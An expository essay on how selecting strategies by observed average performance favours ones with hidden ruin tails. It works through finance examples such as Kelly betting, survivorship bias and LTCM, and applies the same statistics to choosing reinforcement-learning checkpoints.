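# Why selecting on observed average performance favors strategies with hidden ruin tails

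## What is a hidden ruin tail, and what is selection on average performance?

A ruin tail is a small probability of a loss so large that a strategy cannot continue or recover. It is hidden if no such loss appears in the track record, the observed results people use to judge the strategy. Selection on average performance means choosing strategies by comparing their average past results, which is largely how investors choose funds, firms promote traders and engineers pick trained AI systems. This works when past results are a fair sample of what can happen, but a short track record for a strategy with a ruin tail usually includes the gains without the ruinous loss.

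Two hypothetical investment strategies illustrate the problem. Strategy A earns 5% every year. Strategy B has a 5% chance each year of losing everything, regardless of what happened in earlier years, and otherwise earns 8%. B's expected annual return is 0.95 × 8% − 0.05 × 100% = 2.6%, about half of A's. But B has a 77% chance (0.95 to the fifth power) of getting through five years without a loss, in which case its observed average is 8%, compared with 5% for A. Someone who chooses the strategy with the higher average after five years will therefore pick the worse one about three times in four.

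In the remaining 23% of cases, B's average return is at best −13.6%, from four gains of 8% followed by a loss of 100% in the fifth year. No five-year record of B therefore has an average close to 2.6%.

### Mean, win rate and skewness

The 2.6% is B's *mean*, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The 8% is an *observed mean*, the sum of the results in a record divided by their number. Over enough independent years the observed mean gets close to the mean, but B's ruinous years are so rare, and their losses so large, that five years are far too few. A *clean record* is one in which the ruinous event has not occurred. Reading a clean record as proof of safety is what economists call a *peso problem*, an error of inference caused by a rare event that could have happened in the sample but did not. B's *tail premium* is the three points by which it beats A in ordinary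 years, the extra return for carrying the risk of the rare loss.

B also beats A in 95 years of 100, which gives it an excellent *win rate*, the share of periods in which a strategy comes out ahead. Win rate doesn't measure the size of each win or loss. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, complain that investors judge money managers by how often they make money, not by how much they make or lose. Their example is a manager who sells options, which can raise the chance of a gain while lowering the expected result.

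*Skewness* measures how lopsided a set of outcomes is. It is the probability-weighted average of the cubed differences between each outcome and the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). Cubing keeps the sign of each difference, so many small gains and a few huge losses produce *negative skew*. A symmetrical bell curve has skewness zero; B has about −4.1. B's true standard deviation is 23.5 percentage points a year, but in a clean record every year is identical, so the measured spread is zero and B looks exactly as safe as A.

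B is an extreme case of strong negative skew, where most outcomes lie above the mean and a typical short record therefore overstates it. Taleb and Sandis calculate the share of observations above the true mean for smoother distributions. The share is more than 90% for a distribution with a heavy tail of losses, of the type behind the "eighty-twenty" rule. It is 69% or 84%, depending on the spread, for a milder one, a lognormal distribution reflected so that its long tail consists of losses.

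Kay (2003), in *A strategy for hedge funds and dangerous drivers*, called this pattern of many small gains punctuated by occasional large losses a "Taleb distribution", after the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb. His examples include overtaking on the inside, where the gain is a few saved minutes, and the insurance market at Lloyd's of London, where some underwriters insured other syndicates against unprecedented losses and pointed out that they had collected premiums for many years and paid nothing out. Kay's term covers any occasional large loss. A ruin tail is a narrower category, and the difference affects the arithmetic.

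### Why ruin is worse than a large loss

Gains and losses on invested money multiply. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, illustrate this with a coin toss that turns $1 into $1.50 on heads and $0.60 on tails. The average result of one toss is $1.05, a gain of 5%. But a player who keeps staking everything will, over time, see about as many heads as tails, and each head-tail pair multiplies the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per toss. Expected wealth still rises because a few very lucky players win enough to pull up the average.

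The long-run growth rate therefore depends on the average logarithm of the yearly multiplier, not on the average return. Suppose a milder version of B lost half its capital in the bad years instead of all of it. Its mean return would be 5.1%, slightly above A's, but its long-run growth would be only 3.9% a year, below A's 5%. The large losses would reduce its growth, but the strategy could continue from a lower base. With the original B, a bad year multiplies the capital by zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no number of good years can offset it.

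The table follows $100 in each strategy.

| Years | A | B, if not ruined | Chance that B is not ruined | B, average over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $128 | $147 | 77% | $114 |
| 20 | $265 | $466 | 36% | $167 |
| 50 | $1,147 | $4,690 | 8% | $361 |

The last column grows at 2.6% a year, which matches the mean return. But after 50 years the typical holder of B has nothing, and the $361 average comes entirely from the 8% who avoided ruin.

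Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) shows the same gap between the average and the typical outcome in a betting problem. A gambler receives tips over an unreliable wire and can bet on them at even money. If the tips are right with probability *q*, staking the whole bankroll every time maximizes expected capital, which after *N* bets is (2*q*)^*N* times the starting sum. With tips that are right 60% of the time, twenty such bets multiply expected capital by 38, but the gambler has only about a one in 27,000 chance of not being broke by then. Kelly instead proposes staking a fixed fraction of the bankroll, here 20%, which makes it grow more slowly, by about 2% a bet over the long run.

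Kelly also noted that his rule does not always apply. If the game stops after a set number of bets, the right choice depends on how much the gambler minds being broke compared with owning a fortune. If the gambler may bet one new dollar a week and never reinvest the winnings, he should maximize expected value, because nothing compounds and losing one dollar does not prevent the next bet.

Ruin need not be financial. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defines a ruin problem as a situation with a non-zero probability of unrecoverable losses, like that of a gambler who loses his fortune and cannot return to the game. Mathematicians call a state that a process can enter but never leave an absorbing barrier. Small risks of ruin add up with repeated exposure. Someone who takes a one-in-ten-thousand chance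 of ruin ten thousand times has a 63% chance of being ruined, and the probability approaches certainty as the exposures continue. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) extends the point to different risks taken by one person, such as motorcycling, smoking and flying a private plane, which all add to that person's chance of dying.

Ruin is eventually certain only if the risk persists. If B's yearly chance of ruin halved every year, B would have about a 90% chance of surviving forever. Taleb and colleagues make the much stronger claim that the loss from ruin is effectively infinite and no benefit can outweigh it, but they apply this only to irreversible harm to whole systems, such as human extinction. The collapse of one fund causes a finite loss, but a ruined strategy still earns nothing afterwards.

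Two separate mistakes can therefore lead someone to choose B. The observed mean may exceed the true mean, which is a measurement error. The true mean may also be a poor guide to the long run, and more data will not fix that. If B's chance of ruin were 1% a year instead of 5%, its true mean would be 6.9%, higher than A's, but an investor who kept reinvesting everything in B would still eventually lose it all.

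### Selection, and three routes to a bad choice

Selection on average performance means ranking a pool of candidates by their observed mean over their track records and keeping the top one or few, whether by investing in them, hiring them, promoting them or putting them into service. In a pool of only A and B, this picks B 77% of the time after five years. In larger pools, ruin-prone candidates that have been lucky so far can fill the top places. They can get there in three ways.

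*Blind selection* can happen without bad intent. The person who runs B may believe in it, and the person who chooses it may be following a rule that looks sensible. Kay describes how, inside firms, someone who makes small, steady gains is seen as reliable and keeps getting promoted until the large loss occurs. His column offers this observation without data, but the A and B arithmetic shows why one should expect it.

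*Deliberate disguise* requires someone who knows where the risk lies and gains from looking good. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, a speech he gave as the International Monetary Fund's director of research, described a fund manager who sells guarantees against a borrower's default. In most years the manager collects the premiums, the portfolio shows no extra volatility, and the manager seems to beat comparable funds. Occasionally the borrower defaults, and the investors discover the risk they held. Rajan argued that periodic reporting makes tail risks the easiest kind to conceal, and that managers have reason to conceal them when good results raise their pay more than bad results lower it.

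Taleb and Sandis borrow the labels "crooks of randomness" and "fooled of randomness" for this contrast. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside because both have the same clean record. Making managers share the losses discourages crooks immediately. It has little effect at first on the fooled, who see no risk to avoid, but according to Taleb and Sandis, their own losses eventually force them out.

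The remaining route is *survivorship bias*, in which losers vanish from the data. Imagine a hundred funds that all follow strategy B and fail independently. After five years, about 23 have collapsed. A database that lists only surviving funds shows 77, each with an average return of 8% and none with a loss. Here the ruinous event did happen, but the database omits the funds it destroyed. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) explains that the distortion usually runs upward because securities that drop out of an index have typically done badly. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) make the same observation about mutual funds that disappear in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*.

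The routes can combine. According to Taleb and Sandis, many fund companies run numerous funds and quietly bury the ones that lose, so survivorship disguises the risk. The routes still need different fixes. Waiting for a longer record helps against blind selection but not against a database that deletes its failures, and a complete database doesn't help if none of its funds has failed yet.

### An evaluation run is a track record

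Machine learning has its own terms for the same arrangement. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, formally define a policy as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each state of the environment. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a walking robot falling over or reaching its goal. The *return* is the total reward collected in an episode, often with later rewards given less weight.

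Training changes the policy step by step, and chance affects many of the steps. A *seed* is the number that fixes this randomness, so training runs with different seeds produce different policies. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the policy saved at one moment in training. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), for example, saved 21 checkpoints per run, at intervals of 10,000 interactions, and played each one once on each of 32 test maps. A few seeds with a couple of dozen checkpoints each make a pool of about a hundred candidates. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) used five seeds and reported the best checkpoint across all of them, ranked mainly by how many test problems it solved.

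A policy corresponds to a fund's strategy, an episode to a year, and the expected return over all possible episodes to the true mean. Echevarrieta and colleagues note that researchers usually cannot compute this expected return because they do not know exactly how the environment behaves. Researchers instead use the *mean evaluation return*, the average over a finite set of test episodes, and one common rule keeps the checkpoint with the highest value. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of an agent that balances a pole on a moving cart, selected policies by their average cost in a single evaluation run. It warns that the policy selected this way is not necessarily the best.

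*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that a checkpoint tested on too few starting conditions could get a higher mean by luck and be saved as the new best. The paper therefore uses 50 fixed test episodes, after a check that this number could distinguish improvements of the usual size from noise. That is a reasonable standard for ordinary differences, but a policy that fails disastrously in one episode out of 200 would still pass 50 randomly drawn episodes without a failure 78% of the time, almost exactly B's chance of five clean years. And because every check uses the same 50 starting conditions, testing more checkpoints will never reveal a disaster that occurs only from other starting conditions.

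Robotics researchers often use a success rate instead of the return. *RACE* (2026), a paper on choosing checkpoints for robot policies, defines the success rate as the probability that the robot reaches a successful state within the time limit. This is a win rate as defined above. It counts putting a cup in the wrong place and smashing the robot's own arm as one failure each.

Simulated robots differ from funds in that the software resets a robot after it falls and starts a new episode. The evaluator is therefore like Kelly's gambler, who gets a new dollar to bet every week. Suppose a cautious policy scores 100 in every episode, while a reckless one scores 108 in 199 episodes out of 200 and wrecks the robot in the other, scoring zero. The reckless policy's true mean is about 107.5, so it wins the comparison even with unlimited test episodes. But outside the simulator, nothing resets the robot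 after a wreck.

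## How does choosing the best average favour ruin-prone strategies?

A strategy with a probability *p* of ruin each year survives one year with probability 1 − *p* and, if the years are independent, *T* years with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. This is the probability of a clean record. Over five years, it is 77% for Strategy B, as already given, and 95% for a strategy with a 1% yearly chance of ruin.

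A clean record includes the tail premium but not the losses that come with it. Suppose a strategy earns *m* in an ordinary year and loses everything in a ruinous one, which occurs with probability *p*. Its clean records average about *m*, but its true mean is (1 − *p*)*m* − *p*, so the records overstate the mean by about *p*(1 + *m*). For B, that is 0.05 × 1.08, or 5.4 percentage points a year, which is more than its tail premium of three points. With a 5% chance of ruin each year and a safe alternative that earns 5%, any strategy with an ordinary return between 5% and about 10.5% looks better than the alternative on a clean record but has a lower true mean.

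### The share of ruin-prone strategies above a bar

Someone choosing from a large pool of strategies often sets a bar, such as an average return of 8%, and keeps whatever clears it. The danger then depends on what share of the strategies kept are ruin-prone, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, use the rule to find the share of skilled firms among those above a performance threshold, and the same calculation works for ruin-prone strategies.

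Let *π* be the ruin-prone share of the original pool. Let *R* be the probability that a ruin-prone strategy with a clean record averages above the bar, and *S* the probability that a safe strategy does. A strategy that has lost everything will not clear any sensible bar, so the ruin-prone share above it is

*π*(1 − *p*)^*T* *R* / [*π*(1 − *p*)^*T* *R* + (1 − *π*)*S*].

The formula is easier to read as odds, meaning the number of ruin-prone strategies for each safe one. Selection multiplies the original odds by (1 − *p*)^*T* × *R*/*S*. The first factor is below one and reflects the strategies that ruin has already removed. The ratio *R*/*S* reflects the advantage of the tail premium in clearing the bar. If the product is above one, selection raises the ruin-prone share. (With a bar so low that nearly every safe strategy clears it, the product falls below one and selection lowers the share.)

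In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 strategies, 900 are safe, with a true mean return of 5% a year and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The other 100 earn 8% on average in ordinary years, with the same standard deviation, but have a 5% chance each year of losing everything. Returns in ordinary years follow a bell curve, and outcomes are independent across years and strategies.

Averaging over five years shrinks the standard deviation to 4/√5, or 1.79 points. To average more than 8%, a safe strategy therefore has to beat its mean by 3/1.79 = 1.68 standard deviations. The chance of that is 4.7%, so about 42 of the 900 safe strategies do. Of the 100 ruin-prone strategies, about 77 still have clean records, and half of those, about 39, average above 8%. Ruin-prone strategies therefore make up 39/81, or about 48%, of the strategies averaging above 8%, up from 10% of the original group.

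Calculating with odds gives the same result. The odds start at 1 to 9, and selection multiplies them by 0.774 × 0.5/0.0468, or about 8.3, which brings them to 0.92 to 1.

The 81 chosen strategies have an average observed return of about 9.1%, but their true mean is 0.52 × 5% + 0.48 × 2.6%, or about 3.9%. A strategy drawn at random from the original pool has a higher true mean of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 2.6%, or about 4.8%.

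Raising the bar makes the result worse:

| Bar | Safe strategies above it | Ruin-prone strategies above it | Ruin-prone share | True mean of those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 450 | 74 | 14% | 4.7% |
| 8% | 42 | 39 | 48% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 2.3 | 10.2 | 81% | 3.0% |

An investor who picks the strategy with the best average record will end up with a ruin-prone one about 94% of the time. Ranking by average causes this. Discarding only the strategies that have collapsed would have lowered the ruin-prone share from 10% to 7.9%.

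### How this differs from the optimizer's curse

The winner of any noisy comparison tends to perform worse than estimated. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the prize is worth. For decisions in general it is called the "optimizer's curse", a term that Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, traces to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the size of the effect for three equally good options whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average, and with 30 options by about 2.

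The curse is a fault in the estimate and, as Gelman points out, doesn't mean that the optimizer is making bad decisions. If all 1,000 strategies in the pool were safe, about 47 would average above 8% by luck, with an observed mean of 8.7% and a true mean of 5%. Someone who chose them would earn 3.7 points a year less than expected but would be no worse off than with a random draw.

If the safe strategies also differed in quality, choosing the one with the best observed average would help. For example, their true means might vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 point, while luck adds a variance of 3.2 (1.79 squared) to each observed average. The standard correction combines each record with what is known about the whole pool, and here it keeps 1/(1 + 3.2), or about 24%, of a strategy's distance from 5%. A strategy that averaged 9% then has an expected true mean of about 6%. The correction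 shrinks every strategy's distance from 5% by the same proportion, so the order stays the same and the winner is still the best guess.

The order can change if some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of coins with an estimate written on each. One box is labelled 50, with no error. The other nine labels have large random errors, and the highest is 60. All nine boxes contain 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the right choice. But in that puzzle, the possible size of the error is also written on each box. A clean record doesn't reveal this, because ruin-prone strategies have the same visible spread as safe ones.

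In the mixed pool, the same Bayesian correction reverses the ranking, so that among strategies with clean records, those with higher observed averages have lower expected true means. A strategy that averaged 5% has a 2% chance of being ruin-prone and an expected true mean of 4.95%. One that averaged 8% has a 26% chance and an expected mean of 4.4%, and one that averaged 12% has a 94% chance and an expected mean of 2.7%.

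That complete reversal depends on the safe strategies being identical, so that a high average cannot be evidence of a better safe strategy. If both groups vary in quality by 1 point, as in the example above, the expected true mean first rises with the observed average, to about 5.1% for a record of 7%. It then falls to 4.6% for a record of 10% and 4.1% for 12%. Denrell and colleagues describe a similar pattern without ruin. When luck occasionally produces enormous gains, a very high result can indicate a lower expected value than a moderately high one, because more of it is due to luck.

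### Repeated selection and copying

Firms and investors usually review results repeatedly, dropping the weaker strategies and putting more money into the successful ones or imitating them. Suppose that after five years they keep only the 81 strategies above the bar and copy each equally until the pool is back to 1,000. Each copy has the same chance of ruin as the original, but is judged against the same 8% bar on its own results over the next five years.

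Each round multiplies the odds that a strategy is ruin-prone by 8.3. The pool contains about 480 ruin-prone strategies after one round, 880 after two and 980 after three. The pool's true mean falls from 4.8% to 3.9%, then 2.9%, then 2.6%. Ruin destroys almost a quarter of the ruin-prone strategies in every round, but copying replaces them faster.

New performance records normally help distinguish skill from luck, but they can fail to do so when luck persists. Denrell and colleagues simulated 50 firms whose performance was the sum of skill and luck, and replaced the worst 10% in every period. In one version, each firm drew its luck once, from a distribution with very large extremes, and kept it permanently. The share of skilled firms rose at first, then fell back toward its starting level of 50%. As a result, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that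 had survived 20. When firms drew new luck every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising, because no firm could pass many independent tests on luck alone.

Their proof assumes that luck has the same distribution for everyone. In the pool above it does not, because only some strategies can be ruined. Repeated independent tests still filter out ordinary luck, but this makes them very effective at selecting strategies with high returns in ordinary years, which are mostly the ruin-prone ones.

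This kind of selection favours only some kinds of risk. Denrell and colleagues note earlier work in which the practice with the highest expected performance dies out because its results vary so much that a bad spell eliminates it early. Selection can therefore remove a strategy with frequent moderate losses and keep one with a hidden ruin tail. Over several rounds, it removes strategies whose risks people could have seen and measured.

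People who expect to be judged on their records may also change their behaviour in ways that raise *π* before selection. *Reputation Concerns and Slow-Moving Capital* (Malliaris and Yan, 2015) models fund managers who choose between two strategies, each with one good and one bad outcome. Investors see the result, work out which strategy the manager used and correctly revise their estimate of his ability. A manager of average reputation who has a bad first period is replaced by a newcomer and loses the next period's fee.

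The manager in this model earns a fixed share of the fund, with no performance bonus, yet he still prefers the strategy that fails less often, even if its failures are much larger. He will give up expected return equal to the difference between the two strategies' chances of success, multiplied by one plus the higher of their expected returns. If one strategy fails 5% of the time and the other 10%, and the higher expected return is 5%, a skilled manager will give up about 5 points of expected return for the one that fails less often. Malliaris and Yan find the opposite preference in managers with very high reputations, who can survive a small loss but not a large one, and in those with very low reputations, who need a big win. Negative skew is attractive in this model because managers risk being replaced after any bad result, even though investors fully understand the tail.

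### Why it is worse when copies fail together

The calculations so far assume that strategies fail independently. But copies of one strategy usually hold similar positions, and copies of one trained policy are identical, so the same event may ruin all of them.

Suppose that one event, with a 5% chance each year, ruins every ruin-prone strategy in the original pool. In 77% of five-year periods it does not occur, and all 100 ruin-prone strategies have clean records. About 50 of them clear the 8% bar, compared with 39 when failures are independent, and they make up 54% of the chosen group. With independent failures, an observer would have seen about 23 similar strategies collapse, which would strongly suggest that the remaining 77 were also at risk. With a shared trigger, the observer sees no failures until all 100 strategies fail at once.

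The consequences are greater after two rounds of copying, when about 88% of the pool is ruin-prone. Suppose an investor divides her money equally among all 1,000 strategies and rebalances every year, and the mix stays the same. If failures are independent, she loses about 44 strategies a year, but gains on the others exceed those losses and her wealth grows steadily by about 2.9% a year. If failures are shared, she earns 7.7% in 19 years out of 20 and loses 88% in the other. Her mean return is still 2.9%, but her long-run growth rate is about −3.5% a year. Peters and Gell-Mann describe this gap between the mean and the long run. Diversification protects her from it only if the strategies do not fail together.

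Partial overlap is enough to do damage. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for the variance of an average of *N* quantities that each have variance *σ*² and an average pairwise correlation *ρ*:

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*².

Increasing *N* shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. A ruin-prone strategy in the pool has a true standard deviation of about 24 points. Spreading money over 100 of them reduces this to 2.4 points if they are independent. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is 7.9 points, and adding more strategies cannot bring it below 7.5.

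Ross and colleagues found such a floor when they gave seven large language models the same 64 trading scenarios. After they removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between an asset's price and its underlying value, the remaining behaviour was correlated across models, and more strongly among more capable ones. Averaging any number of models could remove only about half of the variance. This was ordinary variation in trading, not ruin, and acting alike was sometimes useful. In simulated markets, the models brought prices closer to underlying value when their information was accurate. But when every model received the same false commentary that the asset was overvalued, pricing errors rose to five to seven times those in a market of random traders.

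Uniformity is therefore not a fault in itself. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make this point in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* about institutions that all use one algorithm for a given kind of decision, and they warn against condemning the practice on a quick analogy with crop failure. The objection to copying ruin-prone strategies is that all the copies are exposed to the same large loss.

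Copying can also increase the chance of ruin, which the pool example holds fixed at 5%. Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility*, simulated a market in which funds borrow to buy an asset when it is cheap, and investors move money toward funds with good recent returns. More aggressive funds borrow more and earn more while prices recover, so they attract more capital, which raises the average level of borrowing in the market.

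Without debt, these funds steady the market by buying when the price falls. A fund at its borrowing limit has to sell instead, because the fall reduces its capital by a larger percentage than its assets and the bank demands repayment. Its selling pushes the price down further and forces other funds to sell too. In one simulation with ten funds, two crashes each wiped out all but the two least aggressive. The outside shocks that set off crashes were typically no larger than usual, but they could ruin funds because the growth of the successful strategy had made the market fragile.

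Something similar happened to Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that bet that price differences between similar assets would disappear. It earned its investors more than 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996. MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, based on interviews with the fund's partners and other traders, reports that managers elsewhere asked their traders why they could not do the same. Banks and other hedge funds took up many of the same positions, and together they held what MacKenzie calls a "superportfolio".

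LTCM spread its positions across countries and asset types, and over five years their correlations had typically been 0.1 or less. The fund used about 0.3 in its risk analyses to allow for error. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and investors everywhere moved into safer assets. MacKenzie argues that imitation made the losses much worse, because each holder who sold to limit his losses moved prices against the rest. Correlations among LTCM's positions jumped to about 0.7. For a large number of equal positions, a rise from 0.1 to 0.7 multiplies the portfolio's standard deviation by about 2.6, even if no single position becomes more volatile. LTCM lost 44% of its capital that month, and 14 banks acquired 90% of the fund in September.

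Many of the trades were still sound. One was a bet that Royal Dutch shares would lose their premium over Shell shares, since both were claims on the same group's income. The premium was about 8% in 1997 and passed 17% during the crisis. It vanished in the spring of 2001, more than a year after the banks finished selling LTCM's portfolio.

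## When does choosing the best average not favour them?

The ruin-prone strategies in the pool of 1,000 were compared only with strategies that earned less in ordinary years and never had an exceptionally good one. The argument is weakest when every strategy in the pool has the same true mean and variance, so that only the shape of the outcomes differs. Ranking by average can then favour strategies with a small chance of an enormous gain instead.

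### Equal means and equal variances

An average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve around the true mean. The standard deviation of that curve is the *standard error*, which equals the standard deviation of a single result divided by the square root of the number of results, *n*. If single results are skewed, the bell curve is slightly off, and the first-order Edgeworth expansion corrects for this. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2021), in *Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion*, study how accurate the correction is. Rearranged, it puts the chance that an observed mean lies more than *x* standard errors above the true mean at about

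1 − Φ(*x*) + *λ*(*x*² − 1)*φ*(*x*)/(6√*n*).

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, *φ*(*x*) is the height of the curve at *x*, and *λ* is the skewness of a single result.

The sign of the correction depends on *x*² − 1, so negative skew raises a strategy's chance of clearing a bar within one standard error of its true mean and lowers its chance of clearing a higher one. Most results of a negatively skewed strategy lie above its mean, which helps it clear moderate bars, but few lie far above it.

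With 25 results, a strategy with a skewness of −1 has a 51.3% chance of averaging above its true mean, compared with 48.7% for one with a skewness of +1. Both have a 15.9% chance of averaging more than one standard error above the mean. The chance of averaging more than two standard errors above it is 1.7% for the negatively skewed strategy and 2.8% for the positively skewed one.

Keeping the top half of a large pool of equally good strategies sets the cutoff near their true mean. Keeping the top 16% sets it one standard error above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is typically more than three standard errors above. Picking a single winner from a large pool therefore favours positive skew more strongly than keeping the top half favours negative skew.

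Ordinary variance also helps a strategy clear a high bar. Suppose the earlier pool also contained a strategy with no risk of ruin, a true mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 12 points instead of 4. Over five years, it would have a 29% chance of averaging above 8%, compared with 39% for a ruin-prone strategy. But its chance of averaging above 10% would be 18%, compared with 10% for the ruin-prone one.

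The Edgeworth correction is unreliable when the rare event is missing from most records. For Strategy B over five years, it gives a 52% chance of averaging above 5%, but the exact figure is 77%. It also gives a 34% chance of averaging above 9%, which is impossible because B never earns more than 8%.

Large samples do not quickly solve the problem. For distributions with a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of up to 9, Derumigny and colleagues calculate that the sharpest existing bound on the error of the plain bell-curve approximation is uninformative for a test at the 1% level until the sample exceeds about 59,000. B's kurtosis is higher, at about 18. For hidden ruin, calculating the exact probabilities is better and often easy.

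### A rare jackpot against a rare ruin

A ruin strategy and a jackpot strategy can be mirror images of each other. Suppose the ruin strategy has a 1% chance each year of losing everything and otherwise earns 6.06%, while the jackpot strategy has a 1% chance each year of gaining 110% and otherwise earns 3.94%. Both have a true mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 10.6 percentage points.

In a hypothetical pool of 500 jackpot strategies and 500 ruin strategies, all independent and ranked by their averages after five years, about 25 jackpot strategies have had their big year. They average 25% or more and rank first. The roughly 475 ruin strategies that have not collapsed rank next, averaging 6.06%, followed by the roughly 475 jackpot strategies that have not had a big year. The 25 or so ruin strategies that have collapsed rank last.

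| Strategies kept | Jackpot | Ruin | Ruin share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Best 25 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Best 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Best 100 | 25 | 75 | 75% |
| Top half | 25 | 475 | 95% |

In the same pool, the ranking favours ruin strategies when the chooser keeps the top half, but jackpot strategies when the chooser keeps only the best one. If ordinary years also vary by 4 points, the share of ruin strategies in the top half drops to 69%, but the single best strategy is still almost certain to be a jackpot strategy.

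Neither choice affects the expected return, which is 5% for every strategy in the pool. But over the long run, money left in a jackpot strategy grows by about 4.7% a year, while money left in a ruin strategy is eventually lost.

In the earlier pool, the strategy with the best average was ruin-prone about 94% of the time. Replacing ten of the 900 safe strategies with jackpot strategies lowers that to about 57%, because there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten hits its jackpot within five years and takes first place.

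People who know how they will be ranked can also shape their results to suit. Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Winning ways*, model contestants who all have the same mean performance but can choose any distribution of outcomes around it, as long as none is below zero. If all winners get the same prize, contestants choose positive skew when fewer than half of them win and negative skew when more than half do. (This dividing line is not the 16% given above because contestants here choose the whole distribution, and their choices move the bar.)

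Under their formula, if only the best of ten contestants wins, a contestant's performance can reach ten times the mean, but half the time it is below 2% of the mean. If everyone except the worst wins, performance never exceeds the mean by more than 11%. Half the time it is within 0.2% of that ceiling, and about 6% of the time it is less than half the mean. This second pattern of many good results and an occasional very bad one is close to a ruin tail. Fang and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment in which participants built their own distributions with a graphical tool, and the skew participants chose generally moved in the predicted directions.

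### What the claim needs

Choosing by observed average favours hidden ruin under these conditions:

1. The strategy earns a tail premium that is visible in ordinary periods. Without one, selection lowers the ruin-prone share, because some of these strategies have already collapsed. The premium can be small. In the earlier pool, about 0.7 points a year is enough with a bar of 5%, and 0.2 points with a bar of 8%. A ruin-prone strategy with the same true mean as a safe one must have a premium, since its ordinary years have to make up for the ruinous ones.
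2. Records are short relative to 1/*p*, the average wait for the ruinous event, which is 20 years for B. With a bar of 5%, selection in the earlier pool stops favouring ruin-prone strategies once records are about 14 years long. Someone who picks only the best record needs far longer, because one lucky survivor is enough to win. It would take about 97 years to have even odds that all 100 ruin-prone strategies had collapsed.
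3. The bar is moderate, or the score rewards smoothness as well as return. Raising the bar made matters worse in the earlier pool only because it contained no lottery-like or very volatile strategies to clear the higher bar.

### Choosers who try one option at a time

Ranking a pool requires a record for every candidate, but people often have to try an option themselves, see how it goes and decide whether to continue. Learning this way introduces two further biases, which can act in opposite directions.

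One case involves small samples. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two options. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before making one choice for real money.

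One problem offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. Another problem offered a sure gain of 3 points or a 10% chance of winning 32, which is slightly better on average. This time 48% of those who read the description took the gamble, compared with only 20% of those who sampled. Learning from samples thus made students more willing to risk the rare loss and less willing to gamble on the rare gain, so it favoured negative skew.

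The students sampled very little, with a median of 15 clicks per problem, or about seven per button. An event with a 10% probability on each click has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven clicks. Across all six problems, 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the rare loss, all 12 students who had seen it less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

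Recent results also influenced choices more, and a rare event is unlikely to be among them. The averages from the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, against 59% for the first half. Losing 32 points cost only 64 cents, so although the experiment is good evidence about how people judge rare events from samples, it is weak evidence about what they do when their savings are at risk.

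The other bias arises when people choose repeatedly and learn from the results. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. People drop an option that starts badly, so they never find out if they were just unlucky, but they stay with one that starts well, and further results correct any excessive optimism. Denrell and March show that learning and competitive selection are therefore biased against risky and unfamiliar options. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also means staying longer with options that really are bad.

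Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the effect can occur even when nobody avoids the option completely. In his example, payoffs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. After a first average of +1, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. After a first average of −1, it is −2/3, because one more result does little to offset the bad start. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.14, and 59% end up with a negative average, even though each has only averaged the payoffs they saw.

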